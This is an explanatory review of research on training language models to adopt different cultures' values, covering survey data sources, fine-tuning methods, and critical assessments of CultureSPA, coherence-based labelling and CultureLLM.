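# Training language models to adopt the values of different cultures, and measuring how steerable they become

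## What it means to steer a model toward a culture's values

When large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about right and wrong, their answers are closer to the values of some societies than of others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that when Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of national values drawn from survey data, all five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Cultural steering means trying to make a model answer according to another society's values when a user asks. A well-worded prompt is sometimes enough, but researchers often train the model further on data about that society and then test how well it adopts those values.

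The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey, asks people whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In Egypt in 2018, 67.4% agreed strongly and another 22% agreed, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. In the United States a year earlier, 4.7% agreed and 79.2% disagreed, according to the American entry, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). (The Egyptian data have five answer categories and the American data three, so only overall agreement and disagreement are comparable.)

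A model can be asked the same question under different instructions, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives typical wordings. The instruction for a default answer is "Answer using your default judgment without adopting a culture or persona", and most chatbots would presumably disagree with the statement, as most Americans do. A culture prompt instead asks for the "values and social norms widely shared in contemporary" Egypt. This prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the answer depends on what the model already learned about Egypt. The model may agree with the statement or pick the middle of the scale. A trained model gets the same culture prompt after its weights have been adjusted on Egyptian data. If the training worked, it agrees, and it keeps agreeing when the wording changes.

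A model steered toward a culture can default to the middle of a rating scale even when many people in that culture choose an extreme. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the profile of an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, then asked it how important God is in life on a scale from 1 to 10. The model answered 5 in 90% of its responses, while 37% of the real men in that group chose 10.

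### Steerable, Overton and distributional pluralism

The usual formal definition of steering comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, which sets out three ways for a model to be pluralistic, that is, able to represent more than one set of human values. Take a set $A$ of attributes, such as groups with a shared culture, schools of political thought or particular values. A response to a question $x$ faithfully reflects an attribute $a$ if it is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. A model $M$ is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if it gives such a response for any $x$ and any $a$ in the set. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, a survey of the field from March 2026, write the condition as

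$$\forall a \in A,\quad M(x,a) = y_{x,a}$$

where $y_{x,a}$ is a response to $x$ that reflects $a$. The "for all" is demanding. A model that answers well as an American and badly as an Egyptian fails the condition for the pair, however good its average. Real models meet it only to a degree, and steerability, as researchers measure it, is that degree: how faithfully a model answers from a specified perspective when it is told which one to take.

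A change in a model's default answers, meaning those it gives when the prompt names no perspective, is not evidence that the model has become more or less steerable, because the definition does not include default behaviour. A model with thoroughly American defaults could still be highly steerable, and training could shift the defaults somewhat toward Egyptian values while making the model worse at answering from any other perspective.

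An Overton-pluralistic model returns the whole set of reasonable answers to $x$, without conditioning on an attribute. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. On the jobs question, the model would present the cases for and against giving men priority, provided both count as reasonable. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance.

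Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. For a reference population $G$, the model should give each answer as often as the population does:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

If $G$ is Egyptians, a model answering the jobs question many times would agree or strongly agree in about 89% of its answers. This form needs a population to match, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. It also reproduces common opinions, including harmful ones, in proportion to how many people hold them.

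Keeping these apart is hard when the attribute is a country, because people in a country hold different opinions. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that 52% of Chinese respondents gave God's importance the lowest score, 1. A model that always answers 1 when asked to speak as a Chinese person gives the most common answer but misrepresents nearly half the population. Whether that is faithful depends on the target the researchers chose. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add that defining an attribute broadly risks stereotyping the people it represents.

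A second trap is to count any change in the answers as success. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a simple check. Measure how far the spread of the model's default answers lies from the spread of answers that real members of the group gave, and call that distance $d_{\text{default}}$. Then steer the model toward the group, measure again, and call the new distance $d_{\text{steered}}$. The gain from steering is

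$$\text{gain} = d_{\text{default}} - d_{\text{steered}}$$

A positive value means steering brought the model's answers closer to those of the people it was meant to match. A model can change its answers a lot and still score zero or below, for instance by exaggerating a difference between countries that is small among real respondents.

### What stands in for a culture

Most work in this literature uses a country or a language as a stand-in for a culture, and anthropologists would not recognise these stand-ins as cultures. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, define culture broadly as the way of life that a group of people shares, from food and clothing to beliefs and customs. In their experiments, however, they sort cultures by geography, cover 18 countries and work entirely in English. Other researchers use language as the stand-in.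 Choenni and Shutova, in *Self-Alignment* (2024), map each language to one country and align the model's answers in that language with that country's values.

Wu and Bodhwani object to treating country and language as interchangeable. Several countries can share a language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared models with survey respondents in 13 combinations of language and country, and used English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. For three of their four models, asking in the local language without naming a country produced answers slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language than asking in English did. Country is therefore probably the better proxy for culture, but it is still crude. Shetty and colleagues point out that values can vary a lot within a country and that most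 studies stop at the national level.

Countries have the practical advantage that survey data exist for them. The World Values Survey (WVS) has run in waves since 1981. Its seventh wave, the one most studies use, collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including religion, gender roles, trust, corruption, migration and democracy. AlKhamissi and colleagues, in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), count 259 questions in this wave, which interviewers asked in the native or dominant languages of each region. For each question and country, researchers get the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. On the importance of God, the Chinese mean is 2.8 out of 10 and the American mean is 6.7, with 39% of Americans choosing 10.

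The Integrated Values Survey combines the WVS with a sister programme, the European Values Study. The two shared a core questionnaire in the 2017–2022 round, and the combined data cover 156,658 people in 92 countries, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). The combined survey has fewer questions than the WVS alone, but its coverage is wider, which matters most in Europe. For example, Czolgowski and Iyasele wanted to know whether a Polish model favours Poles, but they found no Polish respondents in the seventh wave of the WVS and had to use Slovaks instead.

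Both surveys cover more than values. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the integrated survey's questions into 59 groups and judged that 41 of them concern what people think ought to be done. The other groups concern beliefs about how things are, such as whether elections are fair, or personal habits, such as attending religious services. A model trained on the full survey learns these beliefs and habits along with the values.

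Hofstede's dimensions are more abstract. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked from a survey of about 116,000 IBM employees in 53 countries between 1967 and 1973, according to Global IQ's *Geert Hofstede's Six Cultural Dimensions*. From such data he derived scales on which to place whole nations:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal;
- individualism against collectivism;
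- masculinity against femininity, roughly competition and achievement against care and modesty;
- uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity;
- long-term against short-term orientation, which he added in 1991;
- indulgence against restraint, which he added with Michael Minkov in 2010.

A country's position on a dimension is a national average, so it is a poor guide to any one citizen's values. Work on language models uses the dimensions mainly to organise test questions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), for example, uses CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions with two options each. CDEval's individualism questions set personal autonomy against obligations to one's group.

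### Why train at all

Prompting takes almost no effort, and it often helps. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought the answers of later GPT versions closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries, but not for the rest. Czolgowski and Iyasele add that the effect varies unpredictably between cultures and topics, and that the user has to name the culture each time.

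Wedgwood and colleagues measured this inconsistency by putting 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored distances between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary English answers were about 0.34 from those of the matched respondents. Telling it to answer as a person from the respondents' country moved its answers by 0.193 on average but brought them only 0.031 closer to the respondents' answers. Asking it instead to predict how a person from the same country would answer brought them 0.073 closer, more than twice as much. With Qwen3-235B, mentioning that the user came from the country moved the answers by 0.169 and left them very slightly further from the respondents' answers.

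Prompting can fail in two ways. A prompt can only draw on information the model already has, which may include little about, say, Zimbabwean opinion. The model may also have the information but not reflect it in its answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, whose work Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise, found that models could often describe a group's spread of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when generating individual answers. Training on real survey responses could in principle help with both problems. CultureSPA, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains the model on answers it produced itself under a culture prompt. This can address only the second problem, but it is attractive because outside data on many cultures are scarce.

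### How training changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer as an Egyptian and then ask the jobs question, with "agree strongly" as the target. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of examples to make the targets more probable. If every target is the country's most common answer, the model learns only that answer. If the targets are individual people's answers, about two thirds of them on this question will be "agree strongly" and the rest will be other options, and the SFT objective rewards the model for matching those proportions.

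Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

with $B$ and $A$ two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The trained addition, called an adapter, is a small file that can be swapped in and out. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained theirs on fewer than 1,200 examples in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

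In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly use RLHF to turn a raw model into an assistant, and it is a plausible source of the narrow defaults that cultural training is meant to undo. Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF implicitly fits the model to an average human preference and treats disagreement as noise. For example, if most raters reject the jobs statement, the reward model learns to score answers that reject it higher, regardless of the raters who disagreed.

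Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For cultural training, the pairs can come from survey data. Agarwal and colleagues turn a respondent's answers into an everyday dilemma with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that contradicts them. The same data can also be used with different training methods. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on the same WVS questions with SFT, with DPO and with a form of reinforcement learning.

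### One model or several

To cover 18 countries, one can train a joint model on all the data and use a prompt to switch it between cultures. Another option is to train a separate model for each culture, with its own weights or, to use fewer resources, its own adapter. Xu and colleagues tried both designs. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate adapted model for each country they tested, but they take no position on which design is right.

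Whether there is one joint model or a separate model for each culture affects what "steerable" means. A joint model has to recognise the culture in the prompt and respond to it, which is close to the formal definition. With culture-specific models, much of the steering happens outside the model, when someone picks which weights to load. One of these models can fit Egypt very well and be useless for anything else, and the set would still cover every culture on the list. A joint model is easier to deploy. Training it on several cultures exposes it to the contrasts between them, which may help it tell them apart, but the training may also blur them.

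A survey by Shetty and colleagues classifies eleven methods as training-based and steerable: PAlign, CultureSPA, CultureBank, CulturePark, VIM, ValueFULCRA, LoRe, InstructSDG, COUPLE, ValueCausalGraph and CultureLLM. The grouping is loose, since only some of the methods concern national cultures (PAlign works with individual personality, and VIM injects the values of a person or group), and the survey's text describes COUPLE as operating when the model is answering. Agarwal and colleagues' dataset, PLURAL, appeared four months after the survey.

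Studies differ more in how they test models than in how they train them. Survey questions can show that a trained model reproduces a country's recorded answers, but only questions held out of training can show that it generalizes to new ones. Classification tasks, such as spotting offensive language, help show whether the model is useful for judgements that vary by culture. Practical questions about customs test knowledge of how people behave. When a model is given some of a person's questionnaire answers, the rest can test how closely it matches that person. To claim that a model has picked up values more general than one survey's items, researchers need a second value framework or judges from the country itself. They need to compare the whole spread of answers before claiming that it reflects a population's disagreements.

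## Asking survey questions again after training: CultureSPA

The most direct test of a culturally trained model is to give it a survey and compare its answers with those of real respondents. Xu and colleagues tested CultureSPA (self-pluralising culture alignment) this way, using questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). Unusually, its training data contains no human answers. The model writes new survey questions, answers them with and without a culture prompt, and trains on a selection of its own answers.

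### From 260 survey questions to 62,127 training examples

Xu and colleagues started with 260 WVS questions on 13 topics, including religion, corruption, migration and happiness. They told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, that it was a social scientist on the survey team, and asked it for one new question at a time. Each request included five sample questions on the same topic, three from the survey and two that the model had written earlier. They collected 1,000 questions per topic, 13,000 in all, and removed 153 duplicates and badly formatted items.

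One of the remaining questions asks whether a person facing a moral dilemma relies mainly on their own moral compass, on religious teachings or on their community's values. Others make less sense, such as one that asks how important it is to the respondent that new workplace technology leads to more income inequality. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a sample of 260 questions, and 88.5% passed all four criteria. The most common fault was that a question didn't belong to its assigned topic.

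The same model then answered each of the remaining 12,847 questions 19 times. One prompt told it it was a real person with its own values and named no culture. The other 18 each gave it a cultural background, such as Bolivian, German, Thai or Kenyan.

The third step selects the training data. Suppose the model answers the moral dilemma question with "my own moral compass" by default and with "religious teachings" when told it is Nigerian. The question and the second answer go into the Nigerian training data. If the model gives its default answer when told it is Canadian, the question is left out of the Canadian data. The answer changed in 62,127 of the 231,246 question-culture pairs, or 27%. American prompts changed the fewest answers, and Asian and African prompts changed the most. Questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy produced many changes, and questions about happiness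 produced few.

The last step is SFT with LoRA, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The input is the culture prompt and question, and the target is the changed answer. In the basic version, the targets are answers the model already gave to the same prompt, so the training adds no information about any country. It can probably make the model depart from its default answers more readily whenever a prompt names a culture, including on questions where it previously gave its default answer.

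Xu and colleagues also tried a variant called cross-culture thinking, which prompts the model to consider, before it answers, how the target culture resembles three others and differs from three more. This changed more answers and produced 77,086 training examples, a third of all the pairs. The lists of related cultures don't follow geography. Bolivia's three similar cultures are Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine, and Thailand's are Ukraine, China and Bolivia. The lists seem to come from similarities in the survey answers, in which case the variant uses a little outside data after all.

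### The cultural alignment score

To score a model, Xu and colleagues compare its answer to each question with a reference, the most common answer in the target country. Both are option numbers. If $m_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $h_i$ is the reference, the distance between the two sets of answers is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

and the cultural alignment score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

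where $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible.

Suppose a country's most common answers to three questions, each with four options, are 1, 4 and 2. A model that answers 2, 4 and 4 misses by 1, 0 and 2 options, so its distance is $\sqrt{1+0+4} \approx 2.24$. The largest possible miss on each question is 3, so the maximum distance is $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.20$. The score is $100 \times (1 - 2.24/5.20) = 57.0$. If the model's third answer changes from 4 to 3, the distance falls to $\sqrt{2}$ and the score rises to 72.8.

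Scores on this scale look better than they are, because a model would score zero only if its answer and the reference answer were at opposite extremes on every question. If the reference answers were spread evenly over four options, random guessing would score about 47. CultureSPA's average scores all fall between 62 and 69. On four-option questions, a score of 62 means that answers are typically off by about 1.13 options (root mean square), and a score of 69 means they are off by about 0.93.

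The formula also uses raw option numbers, so a question with a 10-point scale can add nine times as much to the squared distance as a question with four options. It treats every list of options as a scale, even when the order is meaningless. One WVS question asks which national aim matters most, with economic growth as option 1, strong defence as 2, more say for citizens as 3 and more beautiful cities as 4. If a country chose growth, a model that picks defence is penalised less than one that picks beautiful cities. In the sample questions that Xu and colleagues print, the question on the impact of immigrants lists "Neither good, nor bad" as two separate options, which may be an error. If the test used the same list, the duplicate would shift the numbers of the options after it.

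A more basic problem is that the reference answer ignores disagreement within a country. The survey asks whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful. Suppose 51% of one country's respondents choose trust and 49% choose caution, while in another country everyone chooses trust. The reference answer is "trust" for both. A model that answers "caution" gets the same penalty for both countries, even though almost half of the first country's respondents gave that answer. The score therefore can't show whether a model reflects variation within a country.

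### Prompting gained more than training

The table gives the average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across the 18 countries. "Real answers" means the prompt also contained five similar WVS questions with the target country's actual majority answers, a technique from *Self-Alignment*.

| Prompt at test time | Untrained | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, cross-culture data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No culture named | 62.29 | – | – |
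| Plain culture prompt | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Cross-culture thinking | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Plain prompt and real answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Cross-culture thinking and real answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Naming the culture in a plain prompt raised the score by 3.93 points. Training added another 1.07 points, or 1.79 with the cross-culture data, so the prompt alone raised the score more than twice as much as the better version of the training. The untrained model with the cross-culture prompt (67.50) even scored slightly higher than the basic trained model with the plain prompt (67.29). The best result with a plain prompt, 68.01, is only half a point above that untrained score. Much of the gain from training with the cross-culture data could fairly be described as building a better prompt into the weights.

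The highest score, 69.11, is 1.45 points above the score with the same prompt but no training. This is some evidence that the benefits of training and prompting add up. But that prompt contains real answers from the target country, so the figure doesn't show what a model can do without survey data.

With the plain prompt, basic training lowered the scores of four countries:

- Ethiopia, from 61.92 to 60.47;
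- Germany, from 69.91 to 69.08;
- China, from 65.51 to 65.10;
- New Zealand, from 71.39 to 71.25.

The scores are averages of three runs, reported without a measure of spread, so the smaller drops and many of the smaller gains may be noise. With the cross-culture data, the scores for Ethiopia and China improved, and only Germany's fell by more than a hundredth of a point.

Xu and colleagues conclude that their method gives more stable improvements for underrepresented cultures, particularly African ones, but the figures for the basic version with the plain prompt don't really support this. The four African countries gained 0.98 points on average, slightly less than the average for all 18 countries, while the United States and Canada gained more than 2 points each. The gap between the highest and lowest country scores widened from 13.1 to 14.8 points. The claim fits the cross-culture version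 much better, since it raised the African average by 2.83 points and Nigeria's score by almost 5.

Training helped more on Mistral-7B, another small open model. Its average with the plain prompt rose from 61.7 to 65.6, and scores improved for all 18 countries. They rose most for Britain (9.1 points) and Germany (8.7), where the untrained model had scored surprisingly low. Scores for the African countries rose by between 2.3 and 4.1 points. The room for improvement evidently depends on how well the model responded to a culture prompt before training.

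### Whether the changed answers are the accurate ones

CultureSPA assumes that an answer that changes when the prompt names a culture is especially representative of that culture. In a signed review of the preprint, Zewail (2024) objected that such a change isn't necessarily the right one and asked how the assumption could be validated.

Xu and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of equal size, one with only changed answers, one with only unchanged answers, and one with a random mix. The unchanged answers improved results for a few countries that the model already favoured, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, but clearly worsened them for Asian and African countries. The random mix improved results across different cultures. The changed answers did best, especially for some poorly represented countries. The researchers infer that answers that stay the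 same under every prompt tend to reflect the model's bias, while answers that adapt readily tend to be accurate.

The same result has a simpler explanation. Training on changed answers teaches the model to respond to the culture named in the prompt, whereas training on unchanged answers teaches it to give its default answer whatever the culture. Naming a culture raises the average score by 3.93 points, so the changes must help on balance, and a model that changes its answers more readily will tend to score higher. This only requires the changes to be right somewhat more often than they are wrong. The experiment supports the selection rule as a practical choice, but it doesn't show that the selected answers are accurate.

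On a question with two options, a changed answer is right exactly when the default was wrong for that country. The rule should therefore work best where the defaults are often wrong and the model tends to change those rather than the correct ones. It also removes every case where the model correctly kept its default. Most people in nearly every country would presumably say that family is very important to them. If the model gives that answer under all 19 prompts, the question disappears from the training data. The remaining data over-represents disagreement between cultures, and a model trained on it could learn to exaggerate differences.

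Ethiopia and China fit the stronger claim poorly. Prompts for African and Asian cultures changed more answers than prompts for other cultures, so these regions supplied many of the changed answers used as training data, yet both countries' scores fell in the basic version. No human answers exist for the generated questions, so checking the training data directly would require surveying new respondents. An easier check is to count, on the 260 original questions, how often a change moved the model toward the country's actual answer and how often it moved the model away.

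Comparisons between countries give the best evidence that the changes carry real information. Xu and colleagues used the alignment score to measure how similar each pair of countries is, both in the survey and in the model's answers. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.87 for the untrained model with the plain prompt and at 0.92 after training on the cross-culture data. In the survey, however, the 18 countries form two groups, one containing North America, Western Europe and Oceania and the other containing the rest. A model could get a high correlation largely by separating those groups, without distinguishing countries within a group, such as Kenya and Nigeria.

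The selection rule does little to capture such finer distinctions, because it compares each culture's answer only with the model's default answer. If the model gives the same answer when responding as a Kenyan, a Nigerian and an Ethiopian, and that answer differs from the default, it enters all three training sets. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAReDiO* that good training data should also distinguish a culture from its neighbours. Their method scores a candidate answer partly by how much it differs from the answers a model generates for other cultures.

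The larger limitation is that the model learns from its own guesses about each culture. Where those guesses are wrong, training can make the errors more consistent. Adding real survey answers to the untrained model's prompt suggests how much the guesses miss. Five real answers raised Bolivia's score by 8.4 points, Thailand's by 7.2, India's by 6.1 and China's by 5.5. Basic CultureSPA training, which used thousands of the model's own guesses, changed the same four scores by only 2.4, 0.7, 0.8 and −0.4 points. Real answers didn't always help, though. They lowered the American and Australian scores by more than 5 points each, and it isn't clear why.

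Xu and colleagues' experiment with more data is consistent with this. Quadrupling the training set to about 240,000 examples raised the average only from 67.29 to 67.53.

### The test questions also seeded the training questions

Xu and colleagues used the same 260 WVS questions as seeds for the training questions and as the test. This is a milder problem than training on the test answers, because the training data contained no human answers. Still, the model was trained on thousands of questions with the same topics, answer formats and style as the test. They told the model to make each new question clearly different from the five samples it was shown, but a question could still resemble one of the other seeds. Some of the 1.07-point gain could come from familiarity with this kind of survey.

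One CultureSPA experiment shows that close copies of the test questions can't explain much of the gain. The researchers repeated the procedure with one seed question per topic, so only 13 of the 260 test questions served as seeds, and kept the amount of training data the same. The average score was 67.28, against 67.29 with all the seeds. Both runs used the same topics and multiple-choice format, so this result doesn't show whether the gain extends beyond WVS-style questions.

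Outside researchers, Yao and colleagues, compared their own method with several existing datasets, including CultureSPA's, on two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. They trained on 1,000 examples per culture, less than a third as many as Xu and colleagues used. They also tested a prompt that told the untrained model to play a person from the culture. Their benchmarks included the WVS and a set of questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, which they chose to avoid overlap with the WVS.

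On the WVS, the unmodified Qwen scored 59.68, compared with 62.00 after training on CultureSPA's data and 64.96 with the role-play prompt alone. After training, it answered 52.83% of the Pew questions correctly, slightly below the unmodified model's 53.28% and 3 points below its result with the role-play prompt. The results were better for Gemma, which scored 67.76 on the WVS after training and 67.22 with the role-play prompt, and answered 56.59% and 54.84% of the Pew questions correctly, respectively. Averaged over all the benchmarks, which also covered cultural knowledge and open-ended conversation, the trained Qwen scored 2.6 points lower than Qwen with the role-play prompt, while the trained Gemma scored about the same as Gemma with the prompt.

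Yao and colleagues were proposing a competing method and used less of CultureSPA's data than its developers did, so these results may understate CultureSPA's performance. Still, the results cast doubt on whether training on self-generated survey answers reliably works better than a good prompt, particularly on questions from a different survey.

### Joint training and side effects

The main results come from the joint model, which averaged 67.29 with all the data, against 66.75 for the culture-specific models. The joint model also scored higher with 40%, 60% and 80% of the data, but lower with 20%, at 65.52 against 66.19. With 20% of the data, both scored slightly below the untrained model, which achieved 66.22 with the same prompt.

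Xu and colleagues suggest that seeing several cultures together helps a model learn how they relate. That is plausible, but the joint model also trained on 62,127 examples, while each separate model trained on an average of about 3,450. Extra practice at following a culture prompt could also explain the joint model's half-point advantage. In experiments with CultureLLM, which starts from real survey answers, separate models did better, so the question remains open.

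Training had small effects on other abilities. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, barely changed (67.61 before, 67.69 after). The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 79.30 to 77.94, and the other two training sets that Xu and colleagues tried also lowered it by about a point. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 67.84 to 69.13, but with four times the data it fell to 66.54, so the rise is weak evidence that the method improves instruction following.

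### Choosing answers that fit together

CultureSPA selects each answer separately, according to whether it differs from the default. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) also draws a group's values out of a model without human answers, but it selects answers that fit together as a set. Mahbub, Pei and Feng reason that a person's opinion on one issue limits which opinions they are likely to hold on related issues, and that a pretrained model has learned these patterns.

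Their procedure starts with claims such as that most people in Brazil think women should have equal rights with men. Each claim needs a label $y_i$, true or false. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization begins with random labels and repeatedly changes them, in search of a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Roughly, it maximises

$$\sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\right)$$

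where $x_i$ is a claim and $P$ is the probability that the model assigns. Early in the search it sometimes accepts a worse set, so as not to get stuck. The labelled claims then go into a prompt as examples, and the model answers new questions about the same country. Its weights never change. Mahbub and colleagues find the labels with a base model, meaning one that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, because they expect it to have kept more diverse perspectives. They use the assistant version only for the final answers. CultureSPA, by contrast, takes both its default and its culture-prompted answers from an assistant model.

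A test of Llama-3.1-70B used 180 questions from international opinion surveys in 13 countries. With only the country's name in the prompt, the model predicted the most common answer to new questions 63.9% of the time. It reached 71.7% with examples it had labelled itself and 71.2% with correct labels from the survey. The model's labels were as useful as the correct ones even though many were wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany.

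To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the labels so that they were just as accurate overall but no longer fitted together. In their main comparison, performance fell to about the level without examples, though a more detailed breakdown in the same paper shows a smaller drop, to 67.0%. Either way, the examples' coherence mattered as well as their accuracy. This suggests a weakness in CultureSPA's rule, since answers chosen one at a time may not form a consistent outlook. However, the examples in this experiment were in a prompt, and coherence may matter less when fine-tuning on thousands of them. Also, because the model itself determines which examples fit together, a coherent set can still be a stereotype.

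The results were worse for smaller models. On the same survey questions, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama fully matched the real labels, and most of the other five models recovered between half and two thirds of the benefit. On three of the four datasets, one 7-billion-parameter model did worse with its own examples than with no examples. CultureSPA's experiments used models of about this size, which may partly explain why its gains were small.

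The method also failed for some countries. Turkey and Jordan gained a lot, but Nigeria and Russia showed no significant improvement and Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues then added a little human information for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, where the method had performed worst. For each country, they fixed the correct survey answers to four of the questions on which the model was least certain, then ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Indonesia improved modestly and Britain substantially. All of these runs used one fixed random seed, so the exact size of the Nigerian gain is uncertain.

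## Testing on culture-dependent classification tasks: CultureLLM and CulturePark

Xu and colleagues trained and tested CultureSPA on survey-style questions. Few people give surveys to chatbots, so it matters more whether training on a country's survey answers changes how a model handles other material. Content moderation is a good test, because a remark that passes as banter in one country can be a serious insult in another. *CultureLLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on real WVS answers and tested them mainly on detecting offensive language, hate speech and similar content. None of the survey questions used for training was about what counts as offensive, so any improvement has to transfer from a different kind of task.

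### Fifty survey answers, reworded ten times each

Li and colleagues chose 50 WVS questions on seven topics: religion, ethics, politics, migration, security, science and general social attitudes. They define cultures by language and cover nine: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They sometimes average the answers from countries that share a language, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish.

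Sixteen of the 50 questions ask how often things happen rather than what people value. Seven of them ask about events in the respondent's neighbourhood, such as robberies or drug sales, and nine ask about events in the country's elections, such as vote-buying. The answers depend on local conditions at least as much as on what people think is right.

Fifty examples are too few for reliable fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues generate more with a method they call semantic data augmentation. The following steps show how the method works on one question, which asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life.

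1. GPT-4 writes several sentences with the same meaning but a different structure. BERT, an older language model, turns the original $x$ and each new sentence $t$ into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A sentence stays only if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above 0.8. Each question ends up with five such sentences.
2. A parser marks the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that could change. This gives a template that begins "The [x] to bring [x] to my parents".
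3. GPT-4 suggests synonyms that suit the context, and the program fills the gaps with a random selection of them. The similarity filter runs again, and each template yields two finished questions.

Each of the 50 questions has five templates, with two versions of each, which makes 500 new examples. Every reworded question keeps the original's answer as its target, so if the Arabic answer to the original is "strongly agree", the target for each reworded version is also "strongly agree".

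Write $D_d$ for the 50 original questions with the answers of culture $d$, and $g(D_d)$ for the reworded ones. Training looks for the model $f^*$ that minimises the average loss $\ell$, the penalty for a wrong answer, over both sets:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^d)\,\in\, D_d \cup g(D_d)}\left[\ell\left(f(x), y^d\right)\right]$$

This is ordinary SFT, done once per culture to produce nine culture-specific models. Li and colleagues also trained a joint model, CultureLLM-One, on all nine sets. The questions are the same in every set and only the answers differ, so the joint model's prompt starts with a line that specifies the culture, such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well".

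The filter lets some mistakes through. One printed example rewords making one's parents proud as bringing them "vanity", which changes the meaning. Such errors are probably uncommon, since 50 people with a strong background in English rated the similarity of 100 pairs at 4.60 out of 5 on average. A bigger limitation is that rewording a question adds no information about the culture, so everything a culture-specific model learns about Korea comes from 50 Korean answers.

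### Results on 59 test sets

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service for about $6 per model. They tested the models on 59 existing datasets with 68,607 texts, mostly social media posts and comments. A typical task is to reply "HS" if a sentence contains hate speech and "NOT_HS" otherwise. The training data are in English, but most test texts are in the target culture's language.

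The metric is the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of texts given that label that deserved it) with recall $R$ (the share of deserving texts that received it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a model can't score well by ignoring a rare label. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which later reused ten of the test sets, reports that a Bengali one has 70 threats among 999 comments. A model that never reports a threat would classify 93% of those comments correctly, but its macro F1 would be only 0.48.

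On average, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and they performed about as well as GPT-4. The joint model beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%. These seem to be percentage points of F1, since the average was 0.556 for GPT-3.5 and 0.597 for the joint model. Adding a Wikipedia passage about the culture to GPT-3.5's prompt made little difference to its performance. This was a weak baseline, though, because the Spanish passage describes Spain, while the survey answers came from Mexico and Argentina.

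The gain was much smaller with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, averaging 2.17%. Chinese improved by about 3 points and Turkish by less than half a point.

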